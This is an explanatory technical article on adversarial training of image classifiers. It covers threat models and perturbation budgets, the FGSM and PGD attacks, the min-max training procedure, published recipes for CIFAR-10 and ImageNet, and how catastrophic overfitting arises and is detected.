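# Adversarial training of image classifiers: what it gains, what it costs, and why it cannot report an attack

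## Adversarial examples and the aim of adversarial training

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. During training, an attack alters the model's inputs to raise its error, and the model learns to give the correct answer anyway. Researchers developed the method mainly on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. It responds to a weakness that became widely known after 2013. A change too slight for a person to notice can make an accurate classifier give a wrong answer, often with great confidence.

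Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, illustrates the weakness in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* with a photograph of a tabby cat. The classifier labels the original correctly with 88% confidence. After a change that people cannot see, it labels the cat as guacamole with 99% confidence. That mistake benefits nobody, as Carlini says, but people do benefit from getting a banned image past a filter or a false face past an identity check. The weakness also matters where there is no attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attack searches for one.

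### How a classifier works, and how an attack uses it

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue brightness for each pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 255. A neural network passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and, in most designs, replaces negative sums with zero. The last layer produces one score per category. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to one. The category with the highest probability is the classifier's answer.

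Training sets the network's weights using labelled pictures. A loss function measures how wrong the network is on each picture. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct category, so it is 0.13 if that probability is 0.88 and 4.6 if it is 0.01. The gradient of the loss shows how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight were increased slightly. The training program moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with the next batch of pictures.

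An attacker can use the same gradient method used in training. The attacker holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. Carlini points out that anyone who can train a model can therefore attack it.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a simple arithmetic explanation of why a tiny change can do so much damage. Suppose a single unit multiplies each of 3,072 inputs by a weight and adds up the products, and every weight has the same size m, some positive and some negative. An attacker who can change each input by ε raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers the others, so every change increases the sum, by 3,072 × ε × m in total. If ε is 8/255 of the brightness range, the increase is about 96m. Random changes of the same size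 mostly cancel and typically shift the sum by about 1.7m. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the popular designs stay close to linear because such networks are easier to train.

### Threat models, budgets and two kinds of accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Anyone testing a defence must first set a numerical limit on the change and describe the attacker. Carlini and colleagues ask that every defence come with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, the claim that a model is robust is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

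An attacker may want the classifier to give any wrong answer, or one particular wrong answer. The attacker's access ranges from full knowledge of the model and its weights (the white-box setting) to only submitting images and reading the answers (a black-box setting). Research on robust classifiers usually assumes white-box access, following a principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works.

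For images, the attacker's capability is mostly defined by a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed. The meaning of ε depends on the norm used to measure the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

For the same 32 by 32 colour image, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets each of the 3,072 values move up or down by at most 8 brightness steps, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and the attacker may change every other value by as much at the same time. If all of them move by the full 8 steps, the ℓ2 length of the change is 1.74, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. The usual ℓ2 budget for such images is only 0.5, which is enough to move every value by a little over 2 steps or a single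 value by half its range. Each budget therefore permits some changes that the other forbids.

Few real attackers measure their changes to an image with a norm. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes an investigation of a commercial detector for phishing pages. Among 4,600 images on which the detector had been uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial ones, made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets are a highly limited model of real threats, but defend them as precise enough to test. They add that a classifier that fails within a small budget will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. Success within the budget is only a minimum requirement, because a classifier that achieves it may still fail against those attackers.

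Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage that it still labels correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, defines robust accuracy more strictly, counting an image only if the classifier is right under every change that the budget allows. For the small image above, each value has up to 17 permitted settings, which makes roughly 10^3,780 candidate pictures. That is too many to try, and no known shortcut gives the exact answer for networks of useful size. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. If the attack misses an adversarial example, the image is wrongly counted as robust, so the published figure is an upper bound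 on the strict one, and a weak attack can make a model seem more robust than it is.

Most of the research uses four public collections of labelled pictures:

| Dataset | Contents | Numbers per image | Categories | Usual ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits in grey | 784 | 10 | 0.3 of the range |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs of animals and vehicles | 3,072 | 10 | 8/255 |
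| CIFAR-100 | Colour photographs of the same size, in finer categories | 3,072 | 100 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | Larger photographs of many kinds of object | Depends on the model | 1,000 | 4/255 |

The MNIST budget can be almost ten times the CIFAR-10 one because an MNIST pixel is in effect either ink or blank paper, and people can read the digits through heavy noise. But the budget still has a limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half the range can turn any picture into uniform grey, which no classifier could identify.

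### From discovery to a standard method, 2013 to 2017

By 2004, researchers had described attacks that deceived simpler classifiers, such as spam filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that deep networks could be deceived too and coined the term "adversarial examples". Their program searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. It found a barely visible change for every sample they tried on every network they studied.

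Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise strong enough to make MNIST digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large left none. They also split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. When they took examples built against one network, enlarged the changes somewhat, and gave them to the other network, it misclassified 43% of them. Random noise of that size caused an error rate under 3%. An attacker can therefore use a substitute model to prepare an attack without seeing the target model.

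The same paper contains an early trial of adversarial training, though its aim was to improve results on ordinary digits. Szegedy and colleagues mixed a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training data, and test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a similar network trained without the pool. But each example required a slow search, which made the approach impractical for large-scale training.

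Goodfellow and colleagues removed that obstacle a year later with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes one gradient and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. They trained an MNIST network on a loss that gave equal weight to clean and attacked digits. With a budget of 0.25, FGSM fooled an ordinary network of the same kind on 89.4% of the test digits and the new one on 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, with error rates of 86% and 90% in two control runs. Accuracy on clean digits improved slightly, which rarely happened in later work on harder datasets. The test used the same attack as the training, so it could not show how the network would fare against a stronger one. When the network misclassified an attacked digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%, so its confidence gave little sign of the error.

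To defend against stronger attacks, Mądry and colleagues framed training as a min-max problem. An inner attack searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most, and training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the result. For the inner attack they chose projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps where FGSM takes one large one. At large budgets, their FGSM-trained networks had no resistance to PGD. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, their PGD-trained network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Ordinary training of a network of this design gave 95.2% clean accuracy, so adversarial training lowered it by 7.9 percentage points. These results are now nine years old and far below the best since, but the min-max form remains the standard.

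Mądry and colleagues also described a guarantee that no allowed change can fool the model if the loss stays low under the worst one. This is true by definition, but it depends on finding the worst change, which PGD does only approximately. To test this approximation, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that attacks of the same kind will not do much better, but it does not prove that no worse change exists.

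### Resisting, certifying and detecting

People often use "robust" to mean three different things. Suppose someone has altered a picture of a cat to fool a classifier. Resisting the attack means still answering "cat". Certifying the answer means proving that no change within the allowed budget could alter it. Detecting the attack means reporting that someone has tampered with the picture, whatever label the classifier gives it.

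Adversarial training aims only to make the network resist attacks. An attacked picture of a cat is labeled "cat" during training, just like the clean picture, and the network has no output that means "attacked". The better the training works, the more similar the network's outputs for the two pictures become.

Certification requires a mathematical proof that covers all the allowed changes at once. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues sketched a method that computes the largest factor by which each layer can magnify a change, then multiplies these factors. A small enough product rules out adversarial examples. For AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, the factors they computed for the eight main layers multiply to nearly 800,000, which is too large to rule out adversarial examples but does not prove that they exist. Later methods do better. Randomized smoothing finds the most likely answer when random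 noise is added to an image, and can prove that this answer holds within some ℓ2 distance. Formal verification analyses the network's own calculations, but NIST considers the computation required a serious obstacle for large networks. Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. A certificate covers only changes to the image the classifier receives, so it cannot show whether someone had already altered that image.

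Reporting an attack is the job of a detector, which labels an input as attacked or not attacked. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of robust classifiers with ordinary ones, treats detectors as a separate strand of research from adversarial training. A detector can correctly identify a tampered picture and still leave its user without a correct label for it. NIST judges detection to be about as hard as building a classifier that withstands the attack.

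Anyone deciding whether to train a classifier adversarially, or whether to trust one trained that way, needs to answer four questions. How much robustness does the training add, measured with an attack strong enough to make the result credible? How much ordinary accuracy is lost, and how much computing does the training require? On which data does the result hold, given that the robust models in Bunzel's survey average 53% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 32% on CIFAR-100 with the same budget? What warning will there be when an attack succeeds?

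## The training procedure, step by step

Mądry and colleagues wrote their min-max problem, the search for weights that keep the loss low even under the worst allowed changes, as a formula:

```
minimise ρ(θ) over θ,  where  ρ(θ) = E(x,y) [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
```

The symbol θ stands for all the network's weights, x for a picture and y for its correct category. L is the loss, usually cross-entropy. The change to the picture is δ, with one number for each colour value, and S is the set of changes that the threat model permits. For CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, S contains every list of 3,072 numbers between −8/255 and 8/255. E(x,y) is the average over all labelled pictures the classifier might be given, which training can only estimate by averaging over the pictures in the training set.

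Because the maximum is inside the average, every picture gets its own worst change, which also depends on the current weights. A set of attacked pictures prepared before training would soon be out of date, because the network would learn to resist those changes while others still fooled it. The program therefore attacks the network again before every weight update. Mądry and colleagues trace min-max problems of this kind to papers that the statistician Abraham Wald published from 1939 onwards.

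### From a batch of pictures to a weight update

The program takes a batch of pictures, holds the weights fixed and runs the inner attack, usually PGD. It starts by adding a random amount between −ε and +ε to every colour value. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to those values and moves each one by a fixed step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. Next, a projection moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted value, and any value below black or above full brightness to that limit. The program repeats the gradient, the step and the projection K times. Finally, it computes the gradient of the loss on the attacked pictures with respect to the weights, using the original labels, and updates the weights once.

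```
for each batch of pictures x with labels y:
    x ← random crop and flip of x
    δ ← random values between −ε and +ε
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
    repeat K times:
        g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
        δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
        δ ← clip(δ, −ε, +ε)
        δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
    h ← gradient of the batch's average L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
    θ ← θ − η · h
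```

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight update, and brightness runs from 0 to 1.

For example, a pixel might have a red value of 120, with a budget of 8 brightness levels and an α of 2. If the random start raises the value to 125, a positive gradient then moves it to 127. A second positive gradient would move it to 129, but the projection puts it back to 128. By then the other 3,071 values have moved too, so the gradient for this one may have changed sign. If so, the next step lowers it to 126. FGSM is the same program with K = 1, α = ε and no random start. It uses one gradient to move every value to the edge of its allowed range, which is 112 or 128 for this one, so it cannot correct the direction in a later step.

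PGD uses only the gradient's sign, not its size. Mądry and colleagues chose this because it makes the step size easier to set. The gradient can be tiny on a picture the network classifies very confidently, and a step proportional to it would hardly change the picture. For an ℓ2 budget, they instead rescale the gradient to a fixed length and step along it. The projection then shrinks the whole change if its length exceeds ε.

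When testing a finished network, a careful attacker restarts PGD from several random points and keeps the best result. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in doing so for each training batch, since every picture gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

A common preprocessing step can shrink the attack's budget without anyone noticing. ImageNet programs usually subtract an average from each colour value and divide by a standard deviation of about 0.225 before the picture enters the network. If the attack adds 4/255 after that division, it changes the original picture by 0.9 brightness levels instead of 4. The attack has to work on the original brightness scale, with the rescaling done inside the model.

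### A linear classifier worked by hand

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact formula. Suppose the classifier tells cats from dogs by multiplying each of the 3,072 colour values by a weight, then adding the products and a constant. The output is "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The margin is the total for a picture of a cat and minus the total for a picture of a dog, so a positive margin means a correct answer.

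The arithmetic of Goodfellow and colleagues also works when the weights differ in size. The worst ℓ∞ change lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the absolute weights average 0.01, they sum to 30.72, and at ε = 8/255 the margin falls by 0.96. A picture with a margin of 2 keeps its correct label with a margin of 1.04, while one with a margin of 0.9 gets the wrong label. No permitted change lowers the margin more, so FGSM solves the inner problem in a single step.

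Adversarial training of this classifier is ordinary training with ε times the sum of the absolute weights subtracted from every margin, so it needs no attack program. With the usual loss for two categories, log(1 + e^(−margin)), the subtraction matters most for pictures the classifier is unsure about. It raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.68 at a margin of 1, but only from 0.00005 to 0.00012 at a margin of 10.

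The deduction also changes which pixels are useful. Suppose a pixel is on average 10 brightness levels lighter in pictures of cats than in pictures of dogs. Ordinary training gives it some weight, because even a weak clue helps. But an attacker can darken it by 8 levels in the cats and lighten it by 8 in the dogs, which leaves it 6 levels darker in the cats on average. Roughly, adversarial training gives a pixel weight only if the gap between the categories exceeds twice the budget, or 16 levels here.

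With an ℓ2 budget, the deduction is ε times the Euclidean length of the weight vector. If every weight had size 0.01, the usual budget of 0.5 would reduce the margin by 0.28. The choice of norm therefore affects which weights the training discourages. In a deep network, the effective weight of each pixel depends on the picture and on the changes to all the other pixels, so no such formula exists and the program has to search.

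### Why the attacked pictures can guide the weights

The weight update treats the attacked pictures as fixed data, although different weights would have produced a different attack. In the linear case, this shortcut gives the right answer. For a picture of a cat, the margin's slope with respect to a positive weight is the attacked pixel value, which is the original value minus ε. The formula with the deduction has the same slope.

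Danskin's theorem, published in 1967, extends this beyond linear models. It requires the set of changes S to be closed and bounded, and the loss's gradient in θ to vary continuously. If a single change δ* is the worst one at the current weights, the gradient of the worst-case loss there equals the gradient of the ordinary loss with δ* held fixed. This is because the loss under δ* never exceeds the worst-case loss and equals it at the current weights, and two smooth curves that touch without crossing have the same slope where they touch.

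Deep networks do not meet these conditions. Units that replace negative sums with zero put kinks in the loss, but Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. More seriously, PGD finds only an approximate maximum, and perhaps only a local one. They answer that the theorem still holds for a smaller region of S in which the change PGD found is the worst. The update then makes progress against that change, but the argument does not guarantee progress against changes in the budget outside that region. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the update can mislead training if the attack falls far short of the maximum, and notes that people usually stop the attack early.

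When several changes to an image tie for the worst, a gradient step against one of them can raise the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues had stated as a corollary that any one of the tied changes gives a direction that lowers it, but *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre and colleagues, 2023) disproved this with a counterexample. In a simpler example, a model has two weights, a and b, and its loss is 3a + b under one change and −2a + b under another, plus the same constant. The two changes tie at a = 0. From there, a gradient step against the first change, with a learning rate of 0.1, lowers a by 0.3 and b by 0.1. The loss under the first change falls by 1.0, but the loss under the second, which is now the worst-case loss, rises by 0.5. A smaller learning rate makes the rise smaller without removing it. Lowering b alone would have reduced both losses.

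Near-ties are probably common in real networks. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD many times around one picture, the runs ended with similar losses, but at points about as far apart as random points in the budget. Latorre and colleagues therefore proposed a method that uses several attacks to choose the direction of the update. On CIFAR-10, their method raised robustness faster early in training, but only in networks with smooth units and without batch normalisation, a common component that rescales a layer's outputs using averages over the batch. Plain PGD training still did better in the usual networks, which have kinked units and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why.

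Proofs that the whole procedure works exist only for very simple cases. Mianjy and Arora (2023) proved that it converges for two-layer networks on linearly separable data, with a modified loss for the attack. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, treated training as a game in which the attacker and the classifier take turns making their best response. They proved that even a linear classifier may never converge in this game, although a stable and robust solution exists. The evidence for the shortcut in deep networks is therefore mainly experimental. In the training runs of Mądry and colleagues, the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily, and the best robust classifiers since then have used the same kind of update.

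### Choosing the budget and the attack's steps

The training budget normally matches the budget in the threat model. Mądry and colleagues found that their networks did at least as well against changes smaller than those used in training. Against larger changes, accuracy fell gradually on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it fell sharply just beyond the training budget of 0.3.

The MNIST network's first layer suggests why. Only three of its 32 filters did anything, and each had a single non-zero weight. They set every pixel below a certain brightness to zero, so changing a dark pixel had no effect unless the change pushed it over that threshold, which a slightly larger budget can do. When Mądry and colleagues built such features by hand into a network without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test picture.

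A budget can also be so large that the attack changes what a picture shows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that people no longer see some CIFAR-10 pictures as belonging to their category after an attack within 8/255. Their preliminary evidence indicates that attacks during training also produce such pictures, so the network has to learn labels that no longer fit.

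The step size depends on the budget, ε, and the number of steps. A random start can leave a value at one edge of its permitted range, 2ε from the other edge, so the steps must add up to at least 2ε for the attack to reach every part of the range. In their 100-step tests, Mądry and colleagues set each step to 2.5ε/100, for a total of 2.5ε. Ten steps of 2/255, now the usual choice for CIFAR-10, also add up to 2.5ε. The seven steps of 2/255 that Mądry and colleagues used in training add up to only 14/255, slightly less than the full width of 16/255. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) uses another rule, ε divided by the square root of the number of steps, which comes from the theory of non-smooth convex functions. For ten steps, this rule gives about 2.5/255, compared with 2/255 under the first.

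More steps bring the attack closer to the maximum loss, but each needs another forward and backward pass through the network. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the loss levelled off after a few steps. Seven steps were still not quite enough, as their larger CIFAR-10 network had 50.0% accuracy under the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% under the 20-step attack. Fewer steps are enough when the perturbation budget is small, because the loss is then closer to linear within it. This helps to explain why ImageNet recipes, with a budget of 4/255, often use only two or three steps.

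### How large the network has to be

An ordinary classifier only needs a boundary that separates the pictures in two categories, but a robust one needs a boundary that also separates the boxes of permitted changes around those pictures, which may require a much more complicated shape. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues tested how much network size matters.

The MNIST experiments began with a very small network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, then repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks gave every digit the same label when trained against PGD, although ordinary training worked on them. The CIFAR-10 experiments compared a standard residual network with one whose layers were ten times as wide. The table gives accuracy on the test images at a budget of 8/255.

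| Training | Network | Clean | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | Standard | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | Standard | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Extra width helped clean accuracy more than robust accuracy. PGD training lowered the standard network's accuracy on clean pictures by 13.3 percentage points and the wide network's by 7.9, but the wide network's robust accuracy was only 2.1 points higher. On the training pictures, the average loss under attack was 1.11 for the standard network and 0.02 for the wide one. The wide network resisted attacks on its training pictures almost completely, but little of that robustness carried over to new pictures.

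Widening the network did not make up for a weak inner attack. Networks trained with FGSM failed against PGD at both widths, although both did better on FGSM-attacked pictures than on clean ones. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces such a narrow set of changes that the network can learn to recognise them.

More recent work suggests that a network can also be too large for the computing available to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million weights on more pictures, using the same total computing as the previous record holder, which had 267 million weights. The smaller network reached 71.6% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the larger one. They found that with high-quality training pictures, the number of weights and the number of pictures should grow at about the same rate.

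### Averaging, augmentation and added pictures

Many recipes keep a second copy of the network whose weights are a running average of the weights being trained. With an averaging rate of 0.995, each update keeps 99.5% of the old average and adds 0.5% of the current weights, so an update's influence halves after about 138 further updates. The averaged copy is the one to test and use. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* reports that adversarial training produces larger and more variable weight gradients than ordinary training, which is one reason to smooth the weights.

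Augmentation randomly alters the training pictures before the attack begins. Mądry and colleagues used only crops and left-right flips, which keep the category the same and make it harder for the network to memorise individual pictures. Stronger alterations make the task harder, and earlier work had advised against them for adversarial training. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that stronger alterations help if training starts from a network that already classifies ordinary pictures well, especially when it then runs for longer.

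Another way to prevent memorising is to add more pictures. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 for training, so the leading recipes add artificial ones from image generators. Their quality matters as well as their number. Bartoldson and colleagues found that better generators let training reach a lower loss with the same amount of computing.

### A full recipe for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet

The leading CIFAR-10 model, from Bartoldson and colleagues, is a WideResNet-94-16, a residual network with 94 layers that are 16 times the basic width. It has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. RobustBench lists the network of Mądry and colleagues at 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy. The Bartoldson model still held first place in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026).

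The inner attack takes ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. The outer loss is TRADES, which adds a penalty, with a weight of 5 here, to the usual loss when the network's outputs for a picture and its attacked version differ. To discourage extreme confidence, label smoothing of 0.1 spreads a tenth of the target probability evenly over all ten categories, so the target is 91% for the correct category and 1% for each of the others.

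The weight updates use stochastic gradient descent with a momentum of 0.9, so each update carries over most of the previous one. A weight decay of 0.0005 pulls all the weights slightly towards zero. The learning rate follows a cyclic schedule, and the averaging rate is 0.995. The network trained on 500 million pictures, counting repeats, with one real picture for every seven artificial ones. Each of the 50,000 real pictures therefore comes up about 1,250 times, while each of the 300 million artificial ones comes up once or twice.

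ImageNet recipes differ from CIFAR-10 recipes mainly because the pictures are larger. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture, so every attack step takes more computation. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, describe four robust ImageNet classifiers trained with three PGD steps at a budget of 4/255. The step size came from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu and colleagues, 2023), which sets it to two thirds of the budget, or about 2.7/255. Three such steps add up to twice the budget, just enough to cross the permitted range.

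Swin-L is the most robust of the four. It is a transformer, a type of network that weighs relations between parts of a picture. The table compares its training recipe with the one for CIFAR-10.

| Setting | Leading CIFAR-10 model | Swin-L on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Budget (ℓ∞) | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Inner attack | 10 steps of 2/255 | 3 steps of about 2.7/255 |
| Length of training | 500 million pictures, mostly artificial | 300 passes through the dataset |
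| Method of weight updates | Gradient descent with momentum | AdamW, which adapts the step for each weight |
| Batch size | 2,048 | 512 |
| Clean accuracy | 93.7% | 79.7% |
| Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | 73.7% | 62.3% |

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training pictures, so 300 passes produce about 384 million attacked pictures, not far below the CIFAR-10 total. The accuracies are not directly comparable, because the ImageNet task has 1,000 categories but the attacks use half the budget. The ImageNet accuracies also come from a sample of only 1,000 test pictures.

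ResNet-101 is the weakest of the four ImageNet models, with 44.5 million weights and 42.2% robust accuracy. Swin-L has 196.5 million weights, but it also had a longer training schedule and stronger augmentation, so the gap of 20 percentage points between them does not measure the effect of size.

The design of the first layer can matter too. Many recent networks reduce a picture's resolution sharply in one initial layer. Singh and colleagues replaced that layer with several convolutional layers that reduce it more gradually. In a small transformer, the change raised clean accuracy from 69.2% to 72.5% and robust accuracy from 44.0% to 48.1%. A small convolutional network gained less than one percentage point on each measure.

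Research papers often train models for much less time when comparing methods. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) trains on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes, with the same ten steps of 2/255 and the same momentum and weight decay as the record model. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls to a tenth of its value after pass 80 and again after pass 90. For ImageNet, the paper uses 50 passes and two PGD steps, which it describes as a balance between the amount of computation and stable training.

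## How training goes wrong and how to notice

Adversarial training can fail while the training loss looks normal. In catastrophic overfitting, which affects single-step training, a network loses nearly all its resistance to strong attacks within about one epoch (one pass through the training pictures). In robust overfitting, the usual problem with multi-step training, robust accuracy on new pictures peaks and then declines over many epochs. Clean accuracy typically keeps rising in both cases, so tracking it doesn't reveal either failure.

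### Catastrophic overfitting

The FGSM-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues had no resistance to PGD at the end of training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that such networks often resist PGD for a while, then suddenly lose that resistance. They named this catastrophic overfitting and showed how much it depends on small details of the attack. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255, tested with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

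| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% |

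The run with the highest clean accuracy had no robustness. Stopping early preserved some robustness but left the network only partly trained, with clean accuracy 14 percentage points lower.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded a collapse during training. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so FGSM had been almost as strong an attack as PGD, which takes more computation.

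FGSM uses a single gradient, which is reliable only if the loss is locally linear, meaning that its gradient hardly changes within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at a picture and the gradient at a random point in the budget around it. A cosine of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. During the collapse, the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. FGSM's step then no longer led towards the worst change, so the network was training on pictures that were hardly attacked. This is a case of gradient masking, in which weak attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist.

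Even a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters can collapse. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained such a network, one filter turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise. When they set that filter to zero, the gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find filters responsible for collapse in deep networks.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also disputed Wong and colleagues' suggestion that a random start helps by giving the network more varied attacks to learn from. To test it, they trained with PGD but pushed every pixel change to the edge of its range, which removed the variety. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for normal PGD training. They think a random start helps because it makes the total change shorter on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. Plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255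 to 7/255 reached 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% they obtained with a random start.

A random start is only a partial remedy. At a budget of 10/255, networks trained with one still ended at 0% accuracy under attack. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70, so a recipe that works for 30 epochs can still fail in a run of 100.

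Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the loss that grows as gradient alignment falls. It prevented the collapse at budgets up to 32/255 and in runs of up to 200 epochs. But it has to differentiate a gradient, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM.

Faster remedies now work about as well as GradAlign. *SORA* (2026) sorts them into methods that add randomness to the attack, add a penalty to the loss, or adapt the attack's step size. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods using the same network and training schedule. On CIFAR-10, GradAlign reached 48.0% under AutoAttack. N-FGSM, which uses larger random noise and does not clip the result to the budget, reached 47.8% in about a third of the time, and the best single-step methods reached about 50%. One method, ELLE, averaged 32.5% over three runs with a standard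 deviation of 25 points, so a single good run is weak evidence that a method is safe.

### Why training does not undo the collapse

The breakdown of local linearity does not explain why further training fails to restore it. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained networks with plain FGSM and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two successive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Robust accuracy with the running average of the weights stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

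Pan then blended the averaged weights with the collapsed ones in varying proportions. Across the blends, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%. The gradient of the training loss therefore barely pushes the weights back towards the robust solution. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) instead compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to react to a trigger pattern hidden in its training data. The two accounts are compatible, because a network that recognises FGSM's pattern can keep its training loss low without being robust.

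Warning signs appear shortly before the collapse. In Pan's runs, the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy dropped. An epoch in this set-up has about 383 batches, so a log written once per epoch would miss the decline. A weak test attack can also hide the collapse. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the network. Wong and colleagues recommended checking one training batch per epoch with a five-step attack, but Pan's result is a reason to use ten steps.

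Pan's remedy is to replace the weights with their running average whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. Accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points in healthy runs, and it fell at least 9.6 points in the first bad epoch of every collapse. With a threshold of 8 points, one run recovered and finished at 50.6% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10 points, the same run reset one epoch later, when the average was already contaminated, and finished at 7.9%.

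The reset was designed for a particular single-step method with extra penalty terms. That method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none of four with it. Four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The reset does not fix plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. The 8-point threshold comes from small residual networks and may need adjusting in other settings.

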